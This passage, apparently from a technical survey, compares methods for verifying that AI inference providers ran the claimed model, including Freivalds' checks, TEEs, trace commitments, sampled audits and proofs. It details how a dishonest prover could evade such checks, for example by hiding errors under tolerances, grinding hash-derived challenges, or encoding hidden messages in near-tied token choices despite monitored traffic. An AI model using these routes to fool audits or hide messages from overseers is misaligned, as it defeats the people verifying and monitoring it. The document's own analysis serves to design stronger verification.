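The TEE computes this sum without the individual scores by adding up the keys, each multiplied by its power aᵢ, and then multiplying the query by the total. The test therefore checks the products in step 1 as well as the exponentials, and it takes one logarithm per row instead of one exponential per score.

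A single wrong exponential always changes the sum, because no power is zero. Two or more errors can cancel, but if the TEE draws each power uniformly from 1 to N after the GPU has returned its results, the probability that they cancel exactly is at most 1/N. Errors that don't cancel can still pass if they fall within the tolerance.

Chen and colleagues also multiply the difference by a random normal number before comparing it with the tolerance. This adds no protection, because the difference is already a single number that the TEE could compare directly. A multiplier close to zero can also bring a large difference within the tolerance.

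The TEE draws its random values in advance and keeps them secret. Reusing a secret is fairly safe with Slalom's exact check, because accepting a correct result reveals nothing. If the check allows a tolerance, the GPU can submit a slightly wrong result and learn from its acceptance that the secret gives that error a small test value. The verifier then has more reason to replace its secrets regularly, even if it never rejects a result.

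### What VeriAttn's tests measured

Chen and colleagues set each tolerance from measurements instead of deriving it. They ran honest computations in FP16, recorded the differences that the TEE found, and set the tolerance at twice the largest difference. Each check used ten repetitions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B when processing a 6,000-token prompt and when generating one token with 10,000 earlier tokens stored.

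| Operation | Checking in the TEE | Recomputing in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and exponentials, prompt | 0.12 s | 2.34 s |
| Sums of values, prompt | 0.036 s | 0.41 s |
| Scores and exponentials, one token | 0.45 ms | 7.34 ms |
| Sums of values, one token | 0.27 ms | 3.73 ms |

Checking is 11 to 20 times faster than recomputing. The gain for the whole model is smaller because the TEE also has to copy data and wait for the GPU. On four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, given a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times faster than a Slalom-style system and 3.14 to 5.19 times faster than a system that ran everything in the TEE. These comparisons don't show how much slower VeriAttn is than an unchecked GPU.

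For replies of 10,000 tokens, VeriAttn generated each token 3.86 to 5.42 times faster than the Slalom-style system and 2.21 to 3.15 times faster than the TEE alone. The Slalom-style system was therefore slower than using no GPU. One reason is that the experiment limited the GPU to storing the keys and values of 2,000 tokens, so the Slalom-style system kept sending it the rest. VeriAttn avoids much of this traffic by computing part of the attention in the TEE, where the keys and values already are. A server with more free GPU memory would gain less from this.

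Chen and colleagues tested detection by corrupting values that the GPU returned. They ran 1,000 corrupted and 1,000 honest trials for each of the four checks in the table. VeriAttn caught every corruption and rejected no honest result.

The corruptions were easier to catch than they may seem. Each one changed a number by 1% of its size or by 0.01, whichever was larger. If the correct exponential is 0.001, adding 0.01 makes it 11 times the correct value, and subtracting 0.01 makes it negative, which the TEE rejects immediately. The faults were also random, whereas a dishonest GPU could choose errors just below the tolerance.

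A thousand honest trials are also few compared with the number of checks in normal use. With no false alarms in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. A 1,000-token reply from a model with 40 attention layers needs at least 40,000 checks of each kind, so a rate of 0.3% would mean 120 false alarms, while an exact check would raise none.

Chen and colleagues also generated 100 tokens with each model, and every token matched the one chosen with standard attention. This shows that honest rounding did not affect the replies, but it does not show that every error within the tolerance would be harmless. VeriAttn also relies on TDX, so the attacks on TDX described earlier would defeat it.

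### The cost of the check on three processors

Veit measured Freivalds' check on ordinary matrix products, without a TEE. The check ran on the same processor as the product and used ten random vectors in 32-bit arithmetic. The table gives the check's running time as a percentage of the product's.

| Size of the square matrices | Apple M5 | AMD MI300X | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 27.8% | 330% | 185% |
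| 4,096 | 5.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| 16,384 | 0.92% | 1.25% | 1.06% |
| 32,768 | not measured | 0.59% | 0.48% |

For matrices of size n = 4,096, ten trials take 30n² multiplications, 0.7% of the n³ in the product. But on the H100 the check took 8.1% as long as the product, because memory access limits the speed of the check. This was with each matrix multiplied by all ten vectors at once. When the GPU handled the vectors one after another, the check took 55% as long as the product. For small matrices, checking on the same GPU takes longer than recomputing the product.

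The check takes longer relative to the large product in BF16, because specialised circuits speed up the product more than they speed up the check. At size 32,768, the check took 1.55% of the product's time on the MI300X and 2.69% on the H100.

Veit then changed one entry of a correct product by different amounts and ran the check with 20 vectors, 40 times for each amount. The check never detected changes of a tenth or half of the threshold, which fits the argument that repetition does little below the tolerance. It detected 60% of changes equal to the threshold on the M5 and 82% on each of the other two processors. It detected all changes of 1.5 times the threshold or more.

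Veit's threshold depends on the norm of the matrix, a measure of its overall size, so it can allow a large error in a single entry. Suppose the tolerance for a 4,096 by 4,096 output is one ten-thousandth of its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If all the entries have similar sizes, this norm is about 4,096 times a typical entry, so an error in one entry could reach 41% of its value before it exceeded the tolerance. Setting the tolerance separately for each row would lower that limit to about 0.6%.

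### Calibrating the tolerance to a device

A tolerance should be as small as the hardware allows, so it helps to measure how much correct products vary. Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured this on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*. They divided the largest difference between the two sides of Freivalds' check by the largest value on one side. They call the highest ratio among correct products the residual floor and set the tolerance at three times that floor.

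For matrices of size 8,192, the floor was 0.000193 in FP16, 0.00153 in BF16 and 0.00161 in 8-bit FP8. It varied little with matrix size and was identical on two cards of the same model. On a consumer card, the RTX 5090, it was 8% to 26% higher. Heating that card from 45 to 80 °C did not change the floor, and the check found no errors in 139,264 products. A verifier can therefore calibrate a tolerance once for each type of GPU, but must do so on trusted hardware.

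In one demonstration, the FP16 tolerance was 0.000606. Flipping a single bit in a correct product raised the ratio to 0.00201, so the check rejected the product. The check also rejected an FP8 product, which had a ratio of 0.00158. But the BF16 tolerance would be about 0.0046, so the same FP8 product would pass.

These FP8 figures appear to leave out the error from converting the inputs to 8 bits. Veit puts the rounding error of a common FP8 format at up to 6.25% per number, which is far too large to be included in a ratio of 0.16%. The check seems to have compared products of numbers that were already in FP8. A verifier that used the original weights would measure a larger difference.

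Alpay and Başaran give the probability of missing a wrong product as 2⁻ᵏ for k random vectors, or 0.4% for the eight they used. This bound assumes exact arithmetic and is too low for errors close to the tolerance τ. By the Gaussian formula, a single wrong row whose error has length τ passes all eight trials about 5% of the time.

They also showed that a prover who knows the random vectors can change a product by 50% of its size without raising the ratio above the tolerance. Comparing answers from four GPUs did not reveal the error when all four returned the same wrong product. The check caught the error on all four when it derived the vectors from a hash of the claimed output, because changing the output then changes the vectors.

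However, the prover can run this version of the check itself before submitting an answer, because it can compute the hash. A single wrong row of length 2τ passes eight trials with probability about 1 in 2,200. The prover could make tiny changes to its answer and test each one until one passed, which would take about 2,200 attempts on average. A verifier that derives its challenge from a hash therefore needs more trials than one that draws it privately after receiving the answer.

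### Whether a cheaper or altered layer would be caught

None of these three groups tested the case where the prover uses quantised weights and the verifier uses the original ones, though a customer might worry about this substitution most. Chen and colleagues corrupted values in attention, Veit changed single entries of a product, and Alpay and Başaran compared number formats and flipped bits.

A rough calculation suggests the check would easily catch 4-bit weights. Suppose the weights of one output follow a bell curve and the largest is four standard deviations from zero. Four-bit quantisation covers this range with seven steps on each side of zero, so each step is 0.57 standard deviations. The typical rounding error is the step divided by √12, or 16% of a standard deviation. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the inputs, the layer's outputs will also be wrong by about 16%.

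With 8 bits, there are 127 steps on each side of zero, and the error falls to about 0.9%. Alpay and Başaran found on an H200 GPU that a prover who doesn't know the random vectors could hide an error of 0.1% of the output at FP16 and 0.5% at FP8. By this estimate, the error from 8-bit weights would be about nine times the FP16 limit but less than twice the FP8 limit. Practical quantisation methods adjust the steps to the weights, and real inputs are not random, so only a measurement could settle the 8-bit case.

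A single altered weight is much harder to catch. Suppose an intruder changes one weight by one standard deviation in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs of similar size. The change affects only one output, which is a sum of 4,096 terms with varying signs, so that output typically changes by about 1/64 of its size. Relative to the length of the whole row of outputs, the change is about 1/4,096, or 0.024%, well below the 0.1% that can go undetected at FP16. An exact check modulo 2³¹ − 1 would catch the same change with near certainty on any input that it affects.

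Small errors can change which token is chosen when two possible next tokens have almost equal scores. Honest runs with the same random seed agree on over 98% of tokens, so rounding alone can change up to one token in 50. At those points, a prover could choose between the leading candidates by introducing errors no larger than those from honest rounding. Cankaya points out that the prover could use these choices to send hidden messages, even if an inspector monitors all its traffic.

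### Running the model again

A verifier with enough hardware can rerun the whole model instead of checking individual layers. *DiFR*, the work by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier, compares the tokens in a reply with the ones a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model in a single pass, which typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the reply one token at a time.

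Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier share the seed for this noise, the verifier can recompute the totals. When its choice differs from the provider's, it records the gap between the two tokens' totals. Rounding usually produces a small gap, and a different model often produces a large one. The verifier caps extreme gaps, then averages the results over many tokens.

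A single token is weak evidence of quantisation, because a quantised model usually produces the same token as the original. For 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC (0.5 for pure guessing) was 0.53 with one token, 0.87 with 30, 0.978 with 100 and 0.9993 with 300. If false alarms must occur in fewer than 1% of honest batches, the corresponding score with 300 tokens is 0.977, and near-perfect detection takes 1,000 tokens.

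The method is less suited to finding one altered word. In an honest run of the same model on an older type of GPU, the verifier's settings would have completely ruled out about one token in 900, so one such token in a reply is weak evidence of tampering.

Comparing the model's internal values gives a much stronger signal per token. In this version of *DiFR*, the provider multiplies the internal values for each token by a random matrix and sends the resulting short list of numbers. The verifier recomputes the list and measures the distance between the two lists. As in the Gaussian check, random combinations reveal the approximate length of an error. The AUC for detecting 4-bit quantisation was 0.9997 with two tokens. As with older methods of this kind, a match does not show that the model wrote the text.

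Karvonen and colleagues also tested the token method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They turned off random token choice, so they didn't need a shared seed. Groq's results were close to those of the original 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a model is worse. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the correct model only when a customer turns off random token choice.

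*DiFR* needs a copy of the weights and much more computation than Freivalds' check, though a verifier checking only for a general loss of quality can test a small sample of replies.

### Making results identical bit for bit

If the verifier could reproduce the provider's rounding exactly, it would need no tolerance. Cankaya found that this is often possible with standard software. Repeated runs gave identical results when the type of GPU, the software versions, the model files, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size stayed the same. The batch size changes during normal operation, so the provider would have to record this extra number for each pass through the model.

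The exceptions came from atomic additions, in which parallel parts of a program add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced them to particular routines for models with integer weights. One version of Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one routine but identical results with another.

The verifier does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, including their approximations of exponentials and square roots. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. The program does not yet cover models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many of the largest do. It also cannot reproduce some of Nvidia's proprietary routines for short inputs.

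Exact reproduction can reveal an altered weight that a tolerance would hide, provided the alteration changes at least one rounded value. The provider can send a hash of the model's internal values at the end of a long text, and the verifier recomputes it. But the verifier has to repeat every rounding step, so it loses the computational saving that Freivalds' check offers. Cankaya therefore proposes checking a random sample. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its computations, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false report. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens would keep about three large server processors busy for a day. This estimate excludes the slowdown from imitating the GPU, which is at least tenfold.

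Providers can remove the dependence on batch size by using routines that always add numbers in the same order. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an implementation by the company Thinking Machines, while Veit reports that the same routines made complete inference 1.6 to 2.1 times slower than a standard program's default settings. The company DeepSeek says the version it built for its V4 models adds little overhead. These routines make replies easier to reproduce, but they also remove evidence that some auditors may want. With ordinary routines, unreported requests that a provider adds to a batch can change the last digits of the other results, and an exact comparison would reveal the change.

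## CommitLLM and Seal, Then Sample: audits of a recorded run

Maverick's server sends the client every layer's output for every token, even when nothing is wrong. A provider can avoid most of this traffic by keeping a record of each run and sending only a commitment to it with the reply. The verifier later chooses which parts of the record the provider must show. It can check those parts as strictly as it likes, but it learns nothing about the rest.

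### Committing before the challenge

The record, or trace, contains the run's intermediate values, such as each layer's output for each token. A single hash of the whole record would commit the provider to all of it, but the verifier would then need the whole record to confirm any part.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this problem. With eight entries, the provider hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves four hashes, then two, then one. It sends only the last hash, the root. To open the third entry later, it sends that entry and three hashes: the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the root it received earlier. For a record with 2²⁰ entries, about a million, an opening contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

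The provider must commit before it learns what the verifier will examine. Suppose a verifier announces that it will examine 8 of a model's 80 blocks. For each of those blocks, the provider can invent an input, run the block correctly and record the result. All eight pass, although the provider ran only a tenth of the model's blocks and took the reply from a model that needs less computation. If the provider has to commit first, it must fix the inputs and outputs of all 80 blocks without knowing which ones it will have to justify.

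The same recorded value must also serve as one block's output and the next block's input, so that the blocks form a chain from the prompt to the reply.

### CommitLLM: auditing public weights on an ordinary processor

*CommitLLM* is a protocol of this kind for models with public weights. CCSD, a cryptography research centre at the University of Buenos Aires, developed it with the software company LambdaClass and announced it in April (CCSD, 2026).

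The verifier builds a key from the public weights. The key contains the model's settings, the root of a hash tree over the weights, and secret random vectors for eight families of matrices: four in the attention part of each block, three in the feed-forward part, and the final matrix that produces a score for each possible next token. The provider runs the model on its GPUs as usual. With each reply, it returns a short receipt that commits it to the trace, the stored attention keys and values, the software settings, the prompt, the randomness used to choose tokens, and the number of tokens.

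In an audit, the verifier names some token positions and a range of layers, and the provider opens the corresponding parts of the trace. The verifier then checks each part of the computation in a different way:

| Part of the run | Check |
|---|---|
| Conversion of a token into its starting vector | Exact, using an opening from the hash tree of the weights |
| Products with weight matrices | Freivalds' check, with a small known error |
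| Conversions to and from 8-bit integers | Exact, by recomputing them |
| Attention | Approximate, by recomputing it and allowing a tolerance |
| Keys and values of earlier tokens | A random sample in a routine audit, all of them in a deep audit |
| Choice of the token | Exact, by applying the stated decoding settings |

The three models on which CCSD reports measurements all use 8-bit integers for both the weights and the inputs to each product, so Freivalds' check can be exact. Unlike with Maverick, a provider that already serves a model in this format needs no special version of it.

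The check takes little work because the product of each matrix and its secret vector is computed in advance, as in Slalom. One block of Llama 70B has about 856 million weights, and the GPU does one multiplication per weight for each token. Checking the results takes about 162,000 multiplications. On an ordinary processor, a routine audit of 10 layers takes about 1.3 milliseconds per token, and a full audit of all 80 layers takes about 10 milliseconds per token.

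Under the older methods that Karvonen and colleagues criticised, a provider could write any text and pass the check by running the genuine model over it. CommitLLM closes this gap by also checking that the genuine model's scores and the stated settings lead to the token in the reply. However, a provider that could choose the randomness freely could try several values and keep the reply it preferred.

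### What attention leaves open

GPUs normally compute attention in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the verifier cannot reproduce it exactly. It recomputes attention from the committed keys and values and compares the result with the committed output after rounding to 8 bits. In LambdaClass' tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context, the largest difference in an honest run was 8 rounding steps for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B, and over 99.8% of the values were within one step. An 8-bit signed integer goes up to 127, so 9 steps is about 7% of the largest value. LambdaClass gives no such figures for the 70-billion-parameter model.

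This tolerance cannot hide an altered weight in a layer that the verifier examines, because the inner part of attention contains no weights and the products on either side of it go through the exact check. But a dishonest provider could shift the attention outputs in every block by amounts within the tolerance. A small shift in each block doesn't guarantee a small change in the reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) cites a construction by Zamir in which small deviations at each layer steer a network's final result.

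A later project, *Freivalds checks*, removes the tolerance by running the whole model in integers. The verifier recomputes attention exactly and applies Freivalds' check to the products with fixed weights. The project has done this for a small six-block model that predicts the effects of actions. To use this method, a provider of large language models would have to change how it serves them, as with Maverick.

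Because attention uses all the earlier tokens, the verifier can be sure of a token only if the keys and values of every earlier token are correct too. A deep audit examines all of these keys and values, but a routine audit examines only some. If a provider falsified the values of one of 1,000 earlier tokens and a routine audit sampled 50 of them, the audit would have a 5% chance of including the false one.

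Recording the trace slows generation by 12% to 14%. Building the commitment adds more time at the end of each reply, which LambdaClass measures separately. It suggests postponing this step until after sending the reply. The provider also has to store each trace for as long as it may be audited, and auditing many tokens takes a lot of bandwidth. The software is a prototype, and a computer-checked proof of its design is unfinished.

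### Seal, Then Sample: chunks and proofs

CommitLLM's verifier needs the public weights to compute the fingerprint Ws. Lim and Yong point out that when the weights are secret, a commitment to them is not enough. A hash of W identifies the matrix but can't be used to multiply W by a random vector. The auditor needs the weights themselves, verifiable openings of them, or some other kind of proof.

Lim and Yong work at TrueOpen, a company that plans to use their protocol in its own inference network. The protocol has the provider prove the correctness of randomly chosen parts of a run. It divides the model into chunks, roughly one for the attention part and one for the feed-forward part of each block, plus three others. This gives 27 chunks for GPT-2, 47 for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and 163 for Llama-2-70B. An audit then has three stages:

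1. The provider runs the model and seals the run by committing to the values at every boundary between chunks.
2. The challenge selects a random sample of chunks.
3. The provider proves that each selected chunk turns its committed input into its committed output using the registered weights. It also proves the anchors, the two chunks that touch the prompt and the reply.

The proofs use sum-check, an interactive method that reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one random point. The verifier works out for itself which chunks the provider must prove and needs only commitments to the weights.

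The anchors tie the record to the prompt and the reply. When Lim and Yong changed a token of the reply after the provider made the proof, the verifier rejected it. But an attacker can invent the values at a boundary inside the model and compute the last chunk correctly from there. The output anchor then passes, and only a proof of a chunk next to that boundary would reveal the forgery.

The table shows what each sample size requires for one run of TinyLlama with room for eight tokens. The last column is the probability that the sample includes a given bad non-anchor chunk.

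| Random chunks | Chunks proved, with anchors | Sealing and proving | Verification | Chance of including the bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 47 | 62.5 s | 0.9 s | 0% |
| 2 | 4 of 47 | 159.1 s | 1.5 s | 4.4% |
| 5 | 7 of 47 | 276.8 s | 1.7 s | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 of 47 | 324.7 s | 3.7 s | 22.2% |
| 45 | 47 of 47 | 1,256.1 s | 17.7 s | 100% |

GPT-2 ran on a laptop, where sealing the run and proving five chunks took 28 seconds and verification took 0.16 seconds. Llama-2-70B ran on a server with two terabytes of memory, where sealing the run and proving five of the 163 chunks took 21 minutes. The proof was 4.34 megabytes, and the verifier checked it in 46 seconds. But running the integer version of the model on a very short text took 13.5 hours, so most of the time is spent before any proving. Lim and Yong did not try to prove all 163 chunks.

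### How closely the proved model matches the original

The proofs apply to an integer version of the model, so a provider could honestly prove every chunk and still serve a worse model than the original. Lim and Yong's first integer version of TinyLlama produced nonsense because it kept the values passed from block to block at only 12 bits. Keeping them at about 24 bits fixed the problem, but the integer version's most likely next token still differed from the original's at about 15% of positions in a test on Wikipedia text. Its perplexity rose from 11.94 to 12.95, or about 8.5%, while the perplexity of the models in Maverick's tests changed by at most 0.2%.

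All the measurements also used test parameters for the commitments. Whoever generates such parameters may learn a secret that makes forgery possible, so a real service would need parameters from a setup that its users trust.

### Two ways to miss an altered layer

An altered layer can escape an audit if the sample does not include it, or if the sample includes it but the check on it fails to detect the error. If the verifier examines k of n layers and one is altered, a wrong response passes with probability at most

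(1 − k/n) + ε,

where ε is the soundness error of the checks. For 8 layers out of 80, the first term is 0.9. With Freivalds' check modulo 2³¹ − 1, ε is about one in 2.1 billion. Making ε smaller would have no practical effect, because almost all of the risk comes from the 72 layers that the verifier doesn't examine.

Auditing a single response therefore has a 10% chance of revealing the altered layer. If the alteration persists and each audit draws a new sample, the chance that 44 audits all miss it is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. A provider audited on one response in 1,000 would serve about 44,000 responses over those 44 audits.

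When b layers are wrong, the probability that the sample misses them all is the number of ways to choose k layers from the n − b correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The table uses this formula for a model with 80 layers and ignores ε.

| Layers examined | Detection, one wrong layer | Detection, eight wrong layers | Audits to detect one wrong layer with 99% probability |
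|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 59% | 44 |
| 20 | 25% | 91% | 17 |
| 40 | 50% | 99.7% | 7 |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A provider that substitutes another model or lowers the precision throughout makes nearly every layer wrong, so checking almost any layer will reveal the change. An intruder who alters the weights of one layer makes only that layer wrong. The later layers compute correctly from the bad output they receive, so they pass if the verifier checks them. In the 70-billion-parameter test, a random sample of 3 of the 161 chunks had a 1.9% chance of including a single bad chunk, and raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits.

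Maverick solved a similar problem within a single layer, where a sparse challenge could miss one wrong output. It used an error-correcting code to spread the error over many positions. Lim and Yong note that their trace has no such encoding, so an error in one chunk stays confined to that chunk.

### A single altered reply

The figure of 44 audits holds only if the alteration affects every audited response. If it affects only one rare prompt, every other response is correct and passes any audit. If the verifier audits one response in 1,000 and examines 8 of 80 layers each time, its chance of catching the one bad response is 1 in 10,000. Later audits improve that chance only if they examine the same response again.

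A user who becomes suspicious of a reply can ask for a second audit, this time of all its layers, if the provider still has the trace. With public weights, checking every layer of a 1,000-token reply would take about 10 seconds, at 10 milliseconds per token. A coding agent could request such an audit before it runs a risky command, though it would have to download about as much data as Maverick's client does. Sampling layers saves far more when each layer needs a cryptographic proof.

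Uniform sampling gives the best guaranteed chance of examining an altered layer when the attacker knows how the verifier chooses layers. If a verifier examines 8 of 80 layers, the 80 probabilities of being examined add up to 8, so at least one layer has a probability of 10% or less. Uniform sampling gives every layer exactly 10%. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the layers by their importance to the output and examines the most critical ones. It reports up to 48% better robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method, but an attacker who knows the ranking can alter a layer near the bottom of it.

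Examining the layers in rotation would cover all 80 in ten audits, so it would catch a persistent alteration sooner. But a provider that keeps track of which layers the verifier has already examined can move the alteration to one of those.

### When the provider can predict the sample

In the Fiat–Shamir transform, a provider derives the challenge from a hash of its own commitment, so it can produce a proof without waiting for the verifier. However, as with the hash-based check on rounded products described earlier, the provider can keep trying commitments until it gets a challenge it can pass. If it altered one of 80 layers and the challenge samples 8, nine out of ten commitments will miss the altered layer.

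Lim and Yong tested this attack on GPT-2. They invented the values at one boundary, which makes the chunks on both sides wrong, and kept changing them until the sample missed both chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds because it did not require running the model again. With 10 of the 25 chunks sampled at random, the attack took 3 attempts on average and never more than 16 in 200 trials. With the sample size used in the 70-billion-parameter test, an attacker would need 1.02 attempts on average to get one bad chunk past the audit.

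The challenge must therefore come from outside, and only after the commitment. The verifier can send a fresh random number, or both sides can use a public beacon, which publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. The provider must also be limited to one commitment per request, because otherwise it could register a thousand records before the beacon's next number and later present whichever one passed. A provider that sees an unfavourable challenge may also refuse to answer, so the rules have to treat a refusal as a failure or penalise it otherwise. Lim and Yong's software accepts an outside challenge but leaves these rules to the service that uses it.

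Combining requests also weakens sampling. Lim and Yong can prove 12 requests together in 182 seconds, instead of an estimated 1,188 seconds separately, because most of the work depends on the weights, not the text. But all 12 requests then share one random sample, so they count as one audit instead of 12.

### Following a random path

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, examine much smaller parts of the trace. The provider commits to every activation, meaning every individual number that a layer outputs, and a trusted party has already published a commitment to the weights. The verifier then follows a random path backwards through the network:

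1. It picks one number in the final output at random.
2. The provider opens that number, all the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The verifier recomputes the chosen number from these and compares.
4. It picks one of the previous layer's numbers at random and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

The provider doesn't have to construct a proof, only openings, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes. However, the openings reveal some of the weights.

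Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single activations chosen at random from the whole network. This worked badly because differences between two models typically appeared only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even when the output was wrong. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the real input.

The method's guarantee depends on a statistical assumption called trace separation. Under this assumption, when two models give sufficiently different outputs for the same input, their activations also differ by at least a certain amount, except with a small probability ε₁. If a random path misses a difference of that size with probability at most ε₂, the provider can pass off another model's run with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. Both ε₁ and ε₂ have to come from experiments because they don't follow from the mathematics of neural networks.

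One experiment used 3,522 pictures of dogs to compare two versions of the image classifier ResNet-18, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. Other experiments used the language model Llama-2-7B. Every path tested showed a difference between the models. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces, for example by swapping the most and least likely tokens in the output and adjusting the earlier activations to fit. None of their forgeries passed, over millions of paths, but a better attack than the ones they tried may exist.

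The guarantee is much weaker against a provider that runs the correct model but alters some of its values. If the provider falsifies one activation in a layer of width N, a random path reaches that activation with probability only 1/N. Altering one weight has the same effect, because it changes one output of its layer. With 4,096 outputs, detecting the change with 99% probability would take almost 19,000 paths. Freivalds' check on the same layer would almost certainly catch the error in one trial. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

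A verifier can find a single wrong step if two servers run the same model and at least one of them is honest. When their answers differ, the verifier compares their records at the midpoint. If the records agree there, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this halving finds the first disputed block among 80 in about seven rounds, and the verifier then needs to check only that block. This method catches the single error that sampling is likely to miss, but it requires doing every run twice, and two honest servers must produce identical numbers.

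### IMMACULATE: proving a few responses

IMMACULATE, Guo and colleagues' system, samples responses instead of layers. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model but can keep the model itself secret. With every response, the provider also commits to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, or just to the list of top candidates. This takes about a kilobyte of storage per token.

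An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and reveals its identity only after it has received the response and the commitment. The provider must then run the full-precision model on the same tokens and prove how far the resulting probabilities are from those it committed to. The auditor flags a response if this distance exceeds a chosen threshold for too many tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the provider ran Llama 3 70B honestly in a 16-bit format. The proportion was 1.7% with 8-bit numbers, and 11% when the provider substituted the 8-billion-parameter version.

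Most responses from a quantised model look normal by this measure. In tests on four models and three sets of questions, the auditor flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of responses from 8-bit quantised models, and between 42% and 99% of responses from a smaller model. It flagged no honest responses, but the tests included only a few thousand of them, so Guo and colleagues used a statistical model of rare events to estimate that the auditor would flag fewer than one in 100,000.

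To protect honest providers further, the paper proposes accusing a provider only after at least four flags among 3,000 audits in a day. In its earlier example, 10% of responses are bad and audits flag 1% of the bad ones. At those rates, the auditor gets three flags a day on average, and four or more on about 35% of days. The provider has about a one in 500,000 chance of avoiding accusation for 30 days.

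Saving the scores lowers the provider's throughput by 1% or less. An audited response takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one, but fewer than one request in 100,000 is audited. The prototype's "proof" is a run inside an Intel TDX enclave on an ordinary processor, so it relies on hardware that the attacks described earlier have broken.

Guo and colleagues argue that a provider gains nothing by committing to false scores, because producing scores closer to the real model's would require running a better model, which costs more. The argument doesn't apply to an intruder who is willing to use extra computation to alter one reply.

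### Penalties and agreements between states

A low detection rate can still deter a provider that has something to lose. Lim and Yong's condition for deterrence is that the probability of an audit, times the probability that the audit detects the cheating, times the penalty, is greater than the gain from cheating. With their 1.9% chance that an audit samples a single bad chunk, the penalty must exceed about 54 times the gain if the verifier audits every response, and 537 times if it audits one in ten.

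Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies similar reasoning to agreements between rival states on developing and using AI. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It assumes a state that wants to break the rules without being caught, such as by secretly training a model or running an approved model for a banned purpose. Such a state has to escape detection every time, because inspectors only need to catch it once.

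In Cankaya's design, devices attached to a data centre's network cables record the traffic and send the inspectors only signed hashes of it, while the operator keeps the data. The inspectors later choose random samples, which the operator must load into an isolated facility on its own site. Computers there rerun the sampled work and report only whether it complied with the rules. Zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about their secret inputs, could replace the reruns if they become practical.

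In the commercial systems, the provider writes its own record, so it could leave out a run and no sample would ever include it. Cankaya's recording devices address this by capturing whatever passes through the cables, though the inspectors also need guards and physical inspections to make sure that no computation bypasses the devices. Because neither state would trust the other's chips, several processors from different suppliers compute the hashes, and the inspectors compare the results.

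A mismatch would not prove that a state had cheated, because a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software could also cause one. A state caught cheating could blame either. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing in advance how much more the operator must disclose after each unexplained mismatch.

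## SafetyNets: a proof for a whole network

Slalom and Maverick give the verifier the output of every linear layer. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) lets a client check a whole network without these intermediate results or a trusted device beside the prover. The client sends a batch of inputs and the server returns the final outputs. The two then exchange short messages in which the server proves that the outputs follow from the inputs and the weights, which both sides know.

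The proof uses sum-check, the 1992 protocol that also underlies the proofs in *Seal, Then Sample*. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) adapted it to matrix products, and SafetyNets uses that version for its linear layers.

### Turning a matrix into a polynomial

Sum-check works on polynomials, so each matrix first needs a polynomial that agrees with its entries. Number the rows and columns of a 2 by 2 matrix M from 0, so that M₀₁ is the entry in row 0 and column 1. The polynomial is

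M(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)M₀₀ + (1 − u)v M₀₁ + u(1 − v)M₁₀ + uv M₁₁.

When u and v are each 0 or 1, three of the four terms are zero and the formula gives the entry in row u and column v. It also gives a value for any other numbers, such as u = 5 and v = 9. This polynomial is called the multilinear extension of the matrix. It is the only polynomial that matches every entry and has no variable raised to a power above one. For a larger matrix, the extension has one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix needs 20 variables.

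The earlier worked example, modulo 101, shows how this helps. Let A contain the two inputs, (1, 1) and (2, 0), and let B be the true weight matrix, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Their product C has rows (4, 6) and (2, 4). The extensions simplify to

A(u, k) = 1 + u − 2uk

B(k, v) = 1 + 2k + v

C(u, v) = 4 − 2u + 2v.

Each entry of C is a row of A times a column of B, so

C(u, v) = Σₖ A(u, k)B(k, v),

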